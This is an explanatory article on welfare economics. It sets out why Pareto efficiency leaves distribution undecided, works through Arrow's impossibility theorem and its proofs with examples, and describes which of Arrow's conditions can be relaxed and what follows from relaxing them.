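# Arrow's impossibility theorem and the criteria for judging policies that help some people and hurt others

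## Why Pareto efficiency leaves distribution undecided

Welfare economics studies whether one policy is better for a society than another. Its most widely accepted standard is Pareto efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). An economy is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But most policies make somebody worse off. When a tariff is cut, for example, shoppers pay lower prices but some factory workers lose their jobs. In 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* that no rule can turn people's rankings of the options into a complete and consistent ranking for society while meeting a few seemingly mild conditions. Economists who want to judge policies that help some people and hurt others must therefore give up one of the conditions or use information that the rankings don't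 contain, and they disagree about which.

In a simple example, Ann and Bob live in an economy with one good, and their government can leave things as they are, reform trade, or tax Bob to help Ann.

| Policy | Ann's consumption | Bob's consumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Trade reform | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Transfer reform | 20 | 25 | 45 |

The trade reform makes the economy ten units richer but leaves Ann two units poorer. The transfer reform doubles Ann's consumption by giving her ten more units, but Bob loses 15. The five-unit difference might be output lost because Bob works less when the tax rate rises.

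### What the Pareto comparison can rank

Each row of the table is a social state, a full description of who gets and does what under a policy. Arrow's description included everyone's goods and labour, the resources in each line of production, and collective activities, even "the erection of statues to famous men". An ordering of social states is a ranking that compares every pair, allows ties, and is transitive, meaning that if x ranks no lower than y and y ranks no lower than z, then x ranks no lower than z.

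A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. No move between two rows of the table qualifies. Moving from the status quo to the trade reform hurts Ann, and moving from the status quo to the transfer reform hurts Bob. Switching between the reforms takes 12 units from Ann or 27 from Bob, depending on the direction. Returning to the status quo from either reform also fails, because whoever gained from the reform would lose that gain.

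The textbook chapter *Optimality and Comparability* stresses that this lack of a ranking is different from a tie. Suppose (10, 40) and (8, 52) were equally good. If Bob got one more unit in the first state, the new state, (10, 41), would be a Pareto improvement on (10, 40), so by transitivity it should also be better than (8, 52). But Ann still prefers (10, 41) and Bob still prefers (8, 52), so the Pareto comparison cannot rank these two states either. The Pareto comparison is transitive but incomplete, so it is not an ordering.

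All of this assumes that Ann and Bob care only about their own consumption, but Arrow's framework lets a person rank social states by any standard, including relative income or equality. If Bob disliked inequality enough to prefer (20, 25) to (10, 40), the transfer reform would be a Pareto improvement. Arrow noted that deciding which preferences ought to count is itself a value judgement.

A state is Pareto efficient if no feasible change from it is a Pareto improvement, and the efficient states make up the Pareto frontier. Efficiency therefore depends on what else is feasible. If the three policies are the only options, all three are efficient. Suppose instead that the government could move the good between Ann and Bob after the trade reform without losing any. Every split of 60 units would then be feasible, and those splits would form the frontier. The status quo would no longer be efficient,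 because (15, 45) gives both people more.

On this wider frontier the Pareto criterion fails in three separate ways:

- It does not rank efficient states against each other. Both (8, 52) and (30, 30) use all 60 units, and moving between them takes 22 units from one person and gives them to the other.
- It may not rank an efficient state above an inefficient one. The trade reform at (8, 52) is efficient and the status quo at (10, 40) falls ten units short of what the economy could produce, yet Ann is better off under the status quo. Even (29, 30), which wastes a unit, does not rank below (0, 60).
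- It allows extreme inequality. At (0, 60) Bob has everything and Ann nothing, and the state is efficient because any help for Ann must come from Bob.

An efficient policy may leave some people worse off than an inefficient one would, in which case it is not a Pareto improvement. People often overlook this when they favor a policy because it is efficient and its rival is not. The rival's inefficiency is a reason to choose some Pareto improvement on the rival, which may not be the efficient policy on offer.

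### Why economists stopped adding up utility

Earlier economists would have had little trouble ranking the three policies. Medema (2023), in *Welfare Economics*, describes how the Cambridge economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou, working in the utilitarian tradition, treated social welfare as a sum of individual utilities, W = u₁ + u₂ + … If each person's utility is the natural logarithm of their consumption, so that every extra unit adds less than the one before, the sums for Ann and Bob are about 5.99 under the status quo, 6.03 under the trade reform and 6.21 under the transfer reform. The transfer reform ranks highest, although it leaves the smallest total to consume.

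This calculation requires more than ordinal utility, which records only the order of a person's preferences. If Ann prefers 20 units to 10 and 10 to 8, the utility numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. With cardinal utility, differences between the numbers also carry meaning. An analyst may rescale the numbers only by multiplying them by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. If Ann's step from 10 to 20 units is worth three times her step from 8 to 10, it stays so under every permitted rescaling. Economists usually derive cardinal utilities from choices between gambles. Even then, Ann and Bob have separate scales, and adding their utilities requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's utility level or gain is larger or smaller than another's (a later section covers the formal treatment).

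The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, attacked a familiar argument for redistribution. The argument starts from the law of diminishing marginal utility, by which the more a person has of anything, the less that person values another unit. Its proponents inferred that people value additional income less as their income rises, so an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, and moving it from the rich man to the poor man raises total utility, provided production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the law as a statement about how one person ranks uses for a good, but he denied that it justifies any conclusion about two people.

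Robbins's reason was that nobody could check the conclusion. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking will not help, since A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. He remarked that a blood test would not measure satisfaction either. Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. On Robbins's account, we could not refute this view, however hateful we found it. In the example, accepting such a claim about Bob would mean multiplying his logarithms by ten. The transfer reform would then fall from first place to last and the trade reform would come first,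 although Ann and Bob would make all the same choices as before.

Robbins concluded that interpersonal comparisons are "essentially normative" and have no place in pure science. His claim was narrower than many readers thought. He allowed that a society might assume people have equal capacities for satisfaction, either for convenience or by appeal to ultimate values, and objected only to presenting this assumption as a scientific finding. He also argued, though this has had less attention, that even a proof that a policy raises total utility would not show that anyone ought to adopt it.

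The book was very influential; Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, counts it among the two most important works on economic methodology of the twentieth century. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, describes how economists then gave up comparing people's gains and losses, when they could have faulted the utilitarian sum for ignoring how utility is distributed. From the 1940s, a "new welfare economics" used the Pareto comparison as its only basic criterion. For Sen this made a bad problem worse, because the utilitarians had at least weighed one person's gain against another's loss, and economists could no longer do even that.

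The retreat did not free economics of value judgements either. The economist Gregory Mankiw has asked who could object to making some people better off and nobody worse off. Robeyns (2013), in *Economics as a moral science*, answers that many citizens and philosophers could, if the change makes the very rich richer while people in misery stay where they are. In the example, a move from (10, 40) to (10, 400) is a Pareto improvement, but someone who thinks large inequalities are bad in themselves may still oppose it. Robbins's second argument applies here as much as it did to the utilitarians, because the fact that a change harms nobody does not establish that society ought to make it. That step requires a value judgement, which often goes unnoticed, probably because most people accept it.

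### The two welfare theorems

Much of the standing of Pareto efficiency in policy debate comes from two theorems about competitive markets.

The first welfare theorem states that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. It assumes that every good has a market, that no buyer or seller can influence prices, that everyone has full information, that nobody's actions affect others except through prices, and that people always want more of something. Where the market outcome falls on the frontier depends on what people own before they trade. If Bob starts with nearly everything, the economy will reach an efficient state in which he still has nearly everything. Robbins argued that calling an outcome an equilibrium does not imply approval of it.

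The second welfare theorem is a partial converse of the first. Under similar assumptions, plus convexity, any Pareto-efficient state can emerge from competitive trading if the government first makes the right lump-sum transfers. Convexity means roughly that people like mixtures of goods at least as well as extremes and that firms do not have increasing returns to scale. A lump-sum transfer is a payment or tax that does not depend on anything the person does, so it distorts no choice. An income tax does not qualify, since people can reduce it by working less.

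Someone must still choose which efficient state to aim for, even though the theorem appears to let economists handle efficiency and leave distribution to others. *Optimality and Comparability* assigns this choice to a social planner with a welfare function, a formula that scores social states by the utilities people have in them. The planner might add up the utilities or look only at the worst-off person, and the two formulas can select different points on the frontier. The theorem shows how to reach either point but gives no reason to prefer one, so the distributive choice has to be assumed.

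The chapter also uses an example from the economist James Mirrlees to illustrate a practical problem. Half the population has high ability and half has low, and everyone has the same tastes for consumption and leisure. A government that can observe ability chooses lump-sum taxes to maximise the sum of utilities. It equalises consumption, because as long as one group consumes less, an extra unit is worth more to that group. It also has the able work more, because their hours produce more. The able therefore end up with the same consumption as everyone else but less leisure.

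Now suppose the government can see only what people earn. An able person can earn as little as a less able one and collect the subsidy meant for the less able. For example, suppose the able are twice as productive, the utility of consumption is its logarithm, and the burden of work is half the square of hours worked. The able are then supposed to work twice as long as the others, but by posing as less able they could have the same consumption for a quarter of those hours. The chapter credits Hammond with a general theorem that, in a large economy, redistribution through optimal lump-sum taxes always gives some people a reason to misreport what they are like.

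Uniform lump-sum taxes avoid this difficulty, but they do little to redistribute and are still hard to collect. When Britain introduced the Poll Tax, which was close to a uniform lump-sum tax, in the late 1980s, unofficial estimates of the number of people who dropped off the registers to avoid it ran as high as a million. Governments therefore redistribute with taxes that do change behaviour, and some output is lost, as it is in the transfer reform. This undermines the division of labour that the second theorem seemed to offer. If a government adopts the trade reform because it is efficient, and the transfer that was to follow proves too costly or never comes, Ann stays at 8, and the government has chosen a distribution that nobody has defended.

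### Arrow's excise-tax argument

Arrow argued in 1950 that the Pareto criterion does not settle even the cases where a policy could benefit everyone. An excise tax on one commodity, for example, stops some purchases that are worth more to the buyer than they cost to produce. Under the usual assumptions, the government could therefore make everybody better off by abolishing the tax and suitably adjusting incomes and direct taxes. But many different adjustments would achieve this, and Arrow wrote that society needs a criterion for choosing among them "before it can make any change at all".

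The trade reform has the same structure. Suppose Bob actually pays Ann t units once the reform is in place (compensation tests address whether it would be enough that he *could* pay). Consumption is then (8 + t, 52 − t), and both people are better off than under the status quo of (10, 40) whenever t is between 2 and 12. A payment of 3 gives (11, 49), and a payment of 11 gives (19, 41). Both people prefer either outcome to the status quo, but Ann prefers the second and Bob the first, so the Pareto criterion does not rank the two. If Bob must give up 1.5 units for every unit that reaches Ann, as in the transfer reform, the range is narrower, but Ann can still end up anywhere between 10 and 16.

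Arrow's wording is perhaps a little strong. A government could choose t at random, and both people would still prefer the result to the old tax. But it could not use Pareto efficiency to justify that t over any other, and Ann and Bob have good reason to ask for a justification, since ten units depend on the choice. Choosing at random also means adopting a principle for dividing the gain.

Arrow's more fundamental objection was that society has no reason to consider only changes that injure no one "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds". If there are 60 units to divide freely, and Ann starts with 10 and Bob with 40, a rule that nobody may lose confines Ann to between 10 and 20 units. If each had started with 25, the rule would have confined her to between 25 and 35. The limits on Ann's share of the 60 units depend entirely on the starting division, and the Pareto criterion,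 as Robeyns also points out, contains no test of whether that division was fair.

Arrow therefore asked for a ranking of all attainable distributions, including those that leave somebody worse off than today. He then investigated whether a society could build such a ranking from its members' own preference orderings.

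## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Suppose three people must choose among three options, A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. If they vote on two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the group adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. The French philosopher Condorcet published this paradox of voting in 1785. Arrow used it to introduce his 1950 paper, with disarmament, cold war and hot war as the options.

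Condorcet and his successors looked for better methods by taking particular ones and studying how they behaved. There are far too many methods for such a search to be complete. A person can rank three options in 13 ways if ties count, so two people can produce 13 × 13 = 169 profiles, where a profile is a list of orderings, one for each person. An aggregation rule assigns a social ordering to every profile. Since each of the 169 profiles could receive any of 13 social orderings, there are 13¹⁶⁹ possible rules, or about 10¹⁸⁸, for just two people and three options. Arrow's innovation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, was to start from properties that a rule ought to have and ask which rules have them. (He called an aggregation rule a "social welfare function", which is easy to confuse with the social planner's welfare function.)

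### The five conditions

x Rᵢ y means that person i ranks x at least as high as y, and x Pᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y. R and P without a subscript stand for society's ranking. In a society of n people, the rule f turns individual rankings into society's ranking, so R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ). The conditions below have been standard since Arrow revised them in 1963.

- Unrestricted domain: f gives a result for every possible profile (R₁, …, Rₙ), however odd anybody's ranking may be.
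- Social ordering: R is always an ordering. It is complete (x R y or y R x, for all x and y) and transitive (x R y and y R z together imply x R z).
- Weak Pareto: if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short: if every person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, then society ranks x against y the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person i such that x Pᵢ y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile.

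Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions.

Weak Pareto requires less than the Pareto comparison, since it applies only when everybody strictly prefers one option to another. A "dictator" in Arrow's theorem need not hold any office, and other people's preferences may decide how two options are ranked when the dictator is indifferent between them.

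Any four of the conditions are compatible. Each rule in this table fails only one, assuming at least three people and three options.

| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair of options | Social ordering |
| Majority vote, used only for profiles where it gives an ordering | Unrestricted domain |
| One fixed ranking, whatever people prefer | Weak Pareto |
| Borda count | Independence |
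| Ann's ranking, whatever the others prefer | Non-dictatorship |

With only two options there is no third one to complete a circle, and majority voting satisfies all five.

### What independence excludes

Independence is the hardest condition to grasp. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, is an example of a voting method it rules out. Each voter ranks the candidates, who earn points for their positions. With four candidates, first place is worth four points, second place three, third place two and last place one.

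The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three voters. The first ranks the candidates A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter's ranking changes to A, C, D, B, then B drops to 9 points and A wins with 10. No voter has changed their mind about A and B, but society's ranking of the two has flipped because the first voter moved C and D above B. Independence forbids this.

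Arrow defended the condition with a different example. Two voters rank four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. Under a Borda count that gives four points for first place, three for second, two for third and one for fourth, x wins with 10 points and z comes second with 8. Then y dies. All three voters had ranked y below x, yet when the remaining candidates are rescored with three, two and one points, x and z tie at 7. Arrow thought that the death of a losing candidate should not change the result in this way.

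This example doesn't quite fit the condition, because a candidate's death changes the list of candidates but not the voters' preferences, while independence compares profiles with different preferences over the same options. A club could run the Borda count once on all four candidates and then cross out y's name, so that x stays ahead of z after y's death. The club's rule would still violate independence. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, though others have defended Arrow.

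A voter who ranks two candidates between A and B may care more about the difference between A and B than a voter who ranks them next to each other, and the Borda count takes some account of this. Independence requires a rule to ignore such evidence and, for each pair, to use only one kind of information from the profile: who prefers which option and who is indifferent. Arrow remarked that this makes every method of social choice, in a generalized sense, a kind of voting. The next section discusses whether society should ignore such evidence.

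### Arrow's proof for two people

In 1950 Arrow did not assume weak Pareto. He had two other conditions in its place:

- Positive association: if x rises or stays where it is in each person's ranking, and nothing else changes, then society still prefers x to any option that it preferred x to before.
- Non-imposition: for any two options x and y, there is some profile in which society prefers x to y. No preference is taboo.

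In Arrow's economic example, Ann and Bob divide ten units of each of two goods. Under option x, Ann gets five units of good 1 and one unit of good 2, written (5, 1), and Bob gets the remaining (5, 9). Under y, Ann gets (4, 2) and Bob gets (6, 8). Under z, Ann gets (3, 3) and Bob gets (7, 7). Arrow assumed that each person cares only about their own bundle and that more of a good is always better. These assumptions do not determine how either person ranks the three options, because moving from any option to another gives each person more of one good and less of the other.

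Ann could rank them in any order. The table gives six possible formulas for her utility from a units of good 1 and b units of good 2. In every formula, her utility rises with the amount of each good, and each formula produces a different ranking.

| Ann's utility | x: (5, 1) | y: (4, 2) | z: (3, 3) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a⁴b | 625 | 512 | 243 | x, y, z |
| a³b | 125 | 128 | 81 | y, x, z |
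| a²b | 25 | 32 | 27 | y, z, x |
| ab | 5 | 8 | 9 | z, y, x |
| 2a² + 3b² | 53 | 44 | 45 | x, z, y |
| 2a² + 5b² | 55 | 52 | 63 | z, x, y |

Ties are possible too. If her utility is a + b, every bundle is worth 6 to her. Similar formulas give Bob every ranking.

An economist may object to the last two rows. The bundle (4, 2) lies exactly halfway between the other two, so anyone who ranks it last prefers both extremes to the mixture. Arrow's assumptions allow this, but the second welfare theorem assumes convexity, which rules it out. Adding a third good removes the problem. There are now ten units of each good, and Ann gets (4, 3, 3), (3, 4, 3) or (3, 3, 4) while Bob gets the rest. Either of them can then have any ranking of the three options even if each good is worth a constant amount per unit to them, which convexity permits.

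Arrow assumed that some rule satisfies his conditions and first showed that society must follow Ann and Bob when they agree. By non-imposition, there is a profile in which society prefers x to y. If x moves to the top of both people's rankings and the other two options stay in their existing order, Ann and Bob both prefer x to y, and by positive association society still does too. By independence, the position of z is irrelevant, so society prefers x to y whenever both people do. The same reasoning works for every other pair.

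Next, suppose that in some profile Ann prefers x to y, Bob prefers y to x, and society prefers x to y. By independence, society prefers x to y in every profile where Ann and Bob disagree in this way. Arrow then used a series of profiles to extend this result from one pair of alternatives to the next.

| Ann | Bob | Ann already prevails on | Both prefer | So society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
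| x, y, z | y, z, x | x over y | y to z | x to z |
| y, x, z | z, y, x | x over z | y to x | y to z |
| y, z, x | z, x, y | y over z | z to x | y to x |
| z, y, x | x, z, y | y over x | z to y | z to x |
| z, x, y | x, y, z | z over x | x to y | z to y |

In the top row, society prefers x to y because Ann prevails on that pair, and y to z because both people do. By transitivity, it prefers x to z. But Bob prefers z to x, so Ann has prevailed over him on a new pair, and by independence she will do so whenever they disagree this way about x and z. Each later row uses the result of the row above it, and after the last row Ann prevails on every pair, in both directions.

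Society also shares Ann's preference when Bob is indifferent or agrees with her, because if it prefers x to y when Bob prefers y to x, then by positive association it still does after x rises in his ranking. Ann is therefore a dictator, which the conditions forbid. So she cannot prevail over Bob on any pair, and by the same argument he cannot prevail over her. Society must therefore be indifferent whenever the two disagree about a pair.

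One more profile shows that this is impossible. Let Ann rank the options x, y, z and let Bob rank them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so society does too. They disagree about y and z, so society is indifferent between them. By transitivity, society prefers x to z. But Ann and Bob disagree about x and z, so society must also be indifferent between those two. This is a contradiction, so no rule satisfies the conditions. An analyst who treats two states as tied whenever the Pareto comparison cannot rank them reaches the same kind of contradiction, as in the earlier example of (10, 40), (10, 41) and (8, 52).

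Yamamoto (2023), in *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem*, wrote out the proof for two people and three options entirely in formal logic, which took 2,313 lines. The proof starts from a single profile in which the two people disagree about a pair of options, and considers each way society could rank that pair. If society ranks the two options equal, transitivity fails somewhere. If it adopts one person's ranking of the pair, that person is a dictator. If it ranks neither option at least as high as the other, its ranking is incomplete.

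### The general proof

Arrow stated that his result held for any number of people, but he wrote out only the two-person case in the 1950 paper. The textbook chapter *Arrow's impossibility result* gives a general proof that closely follows Arrow's 1963 revision and a 1970 book by Sen. The proof works with groups instead of individuals and uses the five modern conditions.

A group is decisive for x over y if society prefers x to y whenever every member of the group does. It is almost decisive if society prefers x to y whenever every member does and everyone outside the group prefers y to x. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) attributes the first term to Arrow and the second to Sen. A decisive group is also almost decisive, because its members' shared preference for x prevails whatever outsiders prefer, including when they all prefer y.

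The proof first shows that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group is almost decisive for x over y, and let z be any other option. Consider a profile in which the members rank the options x, y, z, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. Society prefers x to y because the group is almost decisive, and y to z because everybody does. By transitivity, it prefers x to z. The profile doesn't specify how outsiders rank x against z, so by independence society prefers x to z whenever all the members do. The group is therefore decisive for x over z.

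A symmetric argument shows that the group is decisive for z over y. Suppose its members rank z above x and x above y, while everyone else ranks x below both z and y. Society prefers z to x and x to y, so it prefers z to y. Repeating these two arguments with different options shows that a group almost decisive on one pair is decisive on every pair, however many options there are.

The proof then shows that a decisive group of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts and consider this profile:

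| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Part 1 of the group | x, y, z |
| Part 2 of the group | z, x, y |
| Everyone else | y, z, x |

These are the rankings from the majority cycle. The whole group prefers x to y, so society does too. If society prefers z to y, it agrees with part 2 while everyone else prefers y to z, so part 2 is almost decisive on that pair and therefore decisive on all pairs. If society instead ranks y at least as high as z, then by transitivity it prefers x to z. Only the people in part 1 prefer x to z, so part 1 is decisive.

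Weak Pareto makes the whole population a decisive group. When a decisive group is split in two, one of the parts is also decisive, so repeated splitting eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) separates one person at a time, but halving is quicker and reduces a population of a million to one person in at most 20 rounds.

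The last step depends on the population being finite. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains this using ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a family of groups. If a group is in the family, so is every larger group that includes it. The overlap of any two groups in the family is also in the family, and whenever the population is divided in two, exactly one of the parts is. The decisive groups form an ultrafilter. In a finite population every ultrafilter contains a group of one person, but in an infinite population some do not, and the splitting can go on forever.

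Both proofs rely heavily on independence. Each argument starts from a profile the prover picked for convenience, and without independence its conclusion would hold only for that profile.

A later approach finds the dictator more directly. Suppose everyone ranks a first and b last, so society prefers a to b. Then, one at a time, people move b to the top of their rankings. Once everyone has done so, society must prefer b to a, so some person's move must change society's preference. The rest of the proof shows that this pivotal person is a dictator over every pair. The economist John Geanakoplos wrote a well-known short version. When computer scientists translated it into code that a machine could check, they found missing cases and ambiguous statements. Later authors repaired the gaps, as Yamamoto recounts.

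### How the conditions changed after 1950

Arrow's 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, repeated a mistake from the 1950 paper. His theorem required only that people be free to rank some three options in any way, even if their rankings of many other options were restricted. It did not require a result for every profile. In 1957 the mathematician Julian Blau pointed out that the theorem is false in this form.

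Four options are enough to show the gap. Suppose people may rank x, y and z as they like, but everyone always puts w either first or last. Let society copy Ann's ranking of x, y and z, and put w first or last as Bob does. This rule always gives an ordering, and it satisfies positive association, independence and non-imposition. It also has no dictator, since Ann decides only the order of x, y and z, and Bob decides only where w goes. Arrow's argument shows that someone must dictate over the three options people can rank freely, in this case Ann, but his non-dictatorship condition ruled out only a dictator over all the options. The objection doesn't apply to the two-person proof above because that proof involves only three options.

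Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, notes that Blau's point also affects a proof that the economist Ken-ichi Inada published in 1954. Blau's remedy was to let people rank all the options freely. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism but complained that the revised theorem rested on much stronger assumptions and so lost much of its practical significance. He argued that the essence of Arrow's argument survived, which seems right, since a dictator over three freely ranked options is already objectionable. Arrow nevertheless adopted the unrestricted domain in 1963, which is simpler to state. Some later versions of the theorem use weaker domain conditions that still allow a great variety of profiles.

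In 1963 Arrow also replaced positive association and non-imposition with weak Pareto. The two-person proof used the older conditions to show that society follows unanimous preferences and that Ann still prevails when Bob stops opposing her. Weak Pareto guarantees the first result directly. The decisive-group argument does not need the second, because it leaves the outsiders' preferences open from the start. The older conditions, together with independence and an unrestricted domain, imply weak Pareto, so on such a domain the revised theorem covers every rule that the old one did and some others.

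He could not simply have dropped positive association and kept non-imposition. A society that dislikes one member's opinions might always adopt the reverse of that member's ranking. This rule has no dictator and satisfies non-imposition and independence, but it ignores everyone else and violates weak Pareto whenever the whole society agrees. Tanaka's *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition* describes a 1972 theorem by the economist Robert Wilson on what is possible without weak Pareto. The other conditions plus non-imposition allow only rules with a dictator, rules with an "inverse dictator" of this kind, and the rule that ranks all options equal.

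The wording of the independence condition has changed since Arrow stated it. He wrote about the choice society makes from "a given set" of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* point out that this could mean one particular set or any set. The theorem needs the second reading. Since every pair of options is a set, that reading leads to the pairwise condition that textbooks now use.

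### What does not follow from the theorem

Majority voting produces cycles for only some profiles. If three people each rank three options without ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and only 12 of them produce a majority cycle. In the other 204, majority voting gives a consistent ordering. Arrow acknowledged that "the paradox need not occur", but he was asking about a rule that society adopts before it knows what people will prefer. Such a rule must produce an ordering for the 12 cyclic profiles too. How often cycles arise in practice depends on which profiles are common, which the theorem does not address.

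Some rules that violate Arrow's conditions, such as the Borda count and a fixed ranking, never produce a cycle. A society can therefore have an ordering for every profile if it gives up another condition.

A dictator in Arrow's sense gets their way in every profile, including those where everybody else disagrees. Someone who is on the winning side of every vote under people's actual preferences is not a dictator if they would have lost had others felt differently. The theorem therefore does not imply that somebody secretly rules every democracy.

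The theorem does not apply to the three policies for Ann and Bob if they are self-interested and there is only one good. Ann and Bob then rank the policies in opposite orders, and neither could rank them any other way. Since only one profile is possible, conditions that compare profiles place no restriction on the social ranking. Arrow pointed out that in a one-good world a society could rank states by total output, and use any fixed ranking for states with the same total, without violating any of his conditions.

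He did not think this offered much of an escape from the theorem, and he warned against applying arguments that assume a single good to real situations. A tariff cut changes the prices of many goods, and how much Ann minds depends on which she buys. Even with one good, Ann or Bob might care about equality. Either having many goods or caring about equality brings back the variety of preferences that the proof needs.

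## Which of Arrow's conditions can be given up

Anyone who wants to rank policies that help some people and hurt others must give up at least one of Arrow's five conditions. The conditions differ in how useful they are to an analyst and in how much giving them up makes possible.

### Restricting the domain

An unrestricted domain lets a government adopt a rule before it knows anything about people's preferences. But governments usually know something about them, and Arrow accepted in 1951 that a rule need only handle preferences that could arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie who care only about the size of their own slice. Their rule does not have to cover someone who wants a smaller slice.

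When there is only one good and people are selfish, as in the three-policy example, only one profile is possible, so independence rules nothing out. Society could rank the three policies in 13 ways, and 11 of them satisfy all the remaining conditions. The other two are Ann's ranking and Bob's, and adopting either would make that person a dictator.

Bob's ranking happens to match the ranking by total output: trade reform, status quo, transfer reform. But an analyst who ranks these policies by output gives Bob no power. The encyclopedia quotes Aanund Hylland's remark that in a single profile a dictator may be someone who "simply turns out to be on the winning side on all issues". With more states to rank, output sometimes rises when Bob loses, and he is then no longer a dictator. Arrow's conditions therefore barely narrow the choice among the three policies.

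The theorem holds again when there are several goods and people's tastes differ. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reports a version that Georges Bordes and Michel Le Breton proved for an economy that divides two or more goods among selfish people who have convex preferences and prefer more of each good. Weak Pareto and independence still imply a dictator, at least over the allocations in which everybody gets something.

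The proof starts with three allocations that people could rank in any order, like the divisions in Arrow's two-person proof. Arrow's argument shows that someone is a dictator over those three. Another such trio that shares two of the allocations must have the same dictator, and chains of overlapping trios extend that person's power across the economy. Earlier work had reached the same conclusion for public goods, and *Arrovian theorems for economic domains* (1990) covers economies with both public and private goods. Le Breton and Weymark (2011) survey the large literature in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*.

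Single-peakedness is a restriction that does help in politics. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line, say from left-wing to right-wing, so that each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then always gives an ordering, with the median voter's favourite first.

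Distributive choices rarely have this structure. Suppose Ann, Bob and a third person, Carol, can divide 60 units in three ways.

| Division | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 30 |

If preferences are single-peaked along a line, the middle option of any three is nobody's least favourite. Here each division is somebody's least favourite, so no ordering of the three makes the preferences single-peaked. Majority voting produces a cycle in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. Adding more divisions would not help, because two people can always gain by taking something from the third. Single-peakedness is more plausible when people are choosing only one number, such as the rate of a single tax.

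### Weakening the social ordering

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that a society is not a person, so there is no reason to expect its preferences to be transitive. Arrow answered in 1963 that without transitivity the result can depend on the order in which society compares the options. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. A committee that first votes between A and B, then between the winner and C, will choose C. If it first votes between B and C, then between the winner and A, it will choose A. An analyst who compared reforms in this way would let whoever set the order of comparison determine the result.

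The economist Charles Plott later showed that this defence supports something weaker than an ordering, because choices stay independent of the agenda if strict preference is transitive, even if indifference is not. Sen had already found in 1969 that a rule that guarantees only transitive strict preference can satisfy Arrow's other conditions.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard then proved that every such rule has an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree. Each member also has a veto, so if one member strictly prefers x to y, society never strictly prefers y to x. Weymark found in 1984 that oligarchies also appear if the social ranking is fully transitive but may be incomplete.

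Both results follow from the decisive-group argument. The step that extends a group's power from one pair of options to every pair uses only the transitivity of strict preference, so it still works. Now take two decisive groups, and suppose that everyone in one of them prefers x to y while everyone in the other prefers y to z. Society prefers x to y and y to z, so it prefers x to z. Only people who belong to both groups must share that preference, so those people are decisive by themselves. (There must be some, because two groups with no member in common could make society prefer x to y and y to x at once.)

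Repeating this with all the decisive groups leaves a smallest one, the oligarchy, which lies inside every other. Society cannot overrule any member of the oligarchy, because then everyone except that member would form a decisive group that did not contain the whole oligarchy.

A dictatorship is an oligarchy of one. In a larger oligarchy, whenever members disagree about two options, Gibbard's rules rank the options as equally good, and Weymark's leave them unranked.

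An oligarchy privileges no one only if it includes everybody, which gives every loser a veto. One such rule is the Pareto extension rule, under which society prefers x to y if x is a Pareto improvement on y, and is indifferent between any two options that the Pareto comparison cannot rank. All three policies for Ann and Bob then tie. (10, 41) also ties with (8, 52), and (8, 52) ties with (10, 40), although (10, 41) ranks above (10, 40). This is possible only because the rule does not require indifference to be transitive. If society instead leaves such pairs unranked, the rule is simply the Pareto comparison.

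In a 1976 paper, Suzumura, Douglas Blair, Bordes and Jerry Kelly describe the outcome of widening an oligarchy as "widespread social indifference". They also consider an even weaker requirement, that strict preferences never form a cycle. This guarantees a best option in any finite list and allows supermajority voting, but the necessary majority grows with the number of options. A cycle through m options needs m winning majorities. If each leaves out less than 1/m of the population, somebody belongs to all of them and must have cyclical preferences, which the theory excludes. Three options therefore require a majority of more than two-thirds, and 20 options more than 95%, so a government choosing among many possible tax schedules would need near-unanimity.

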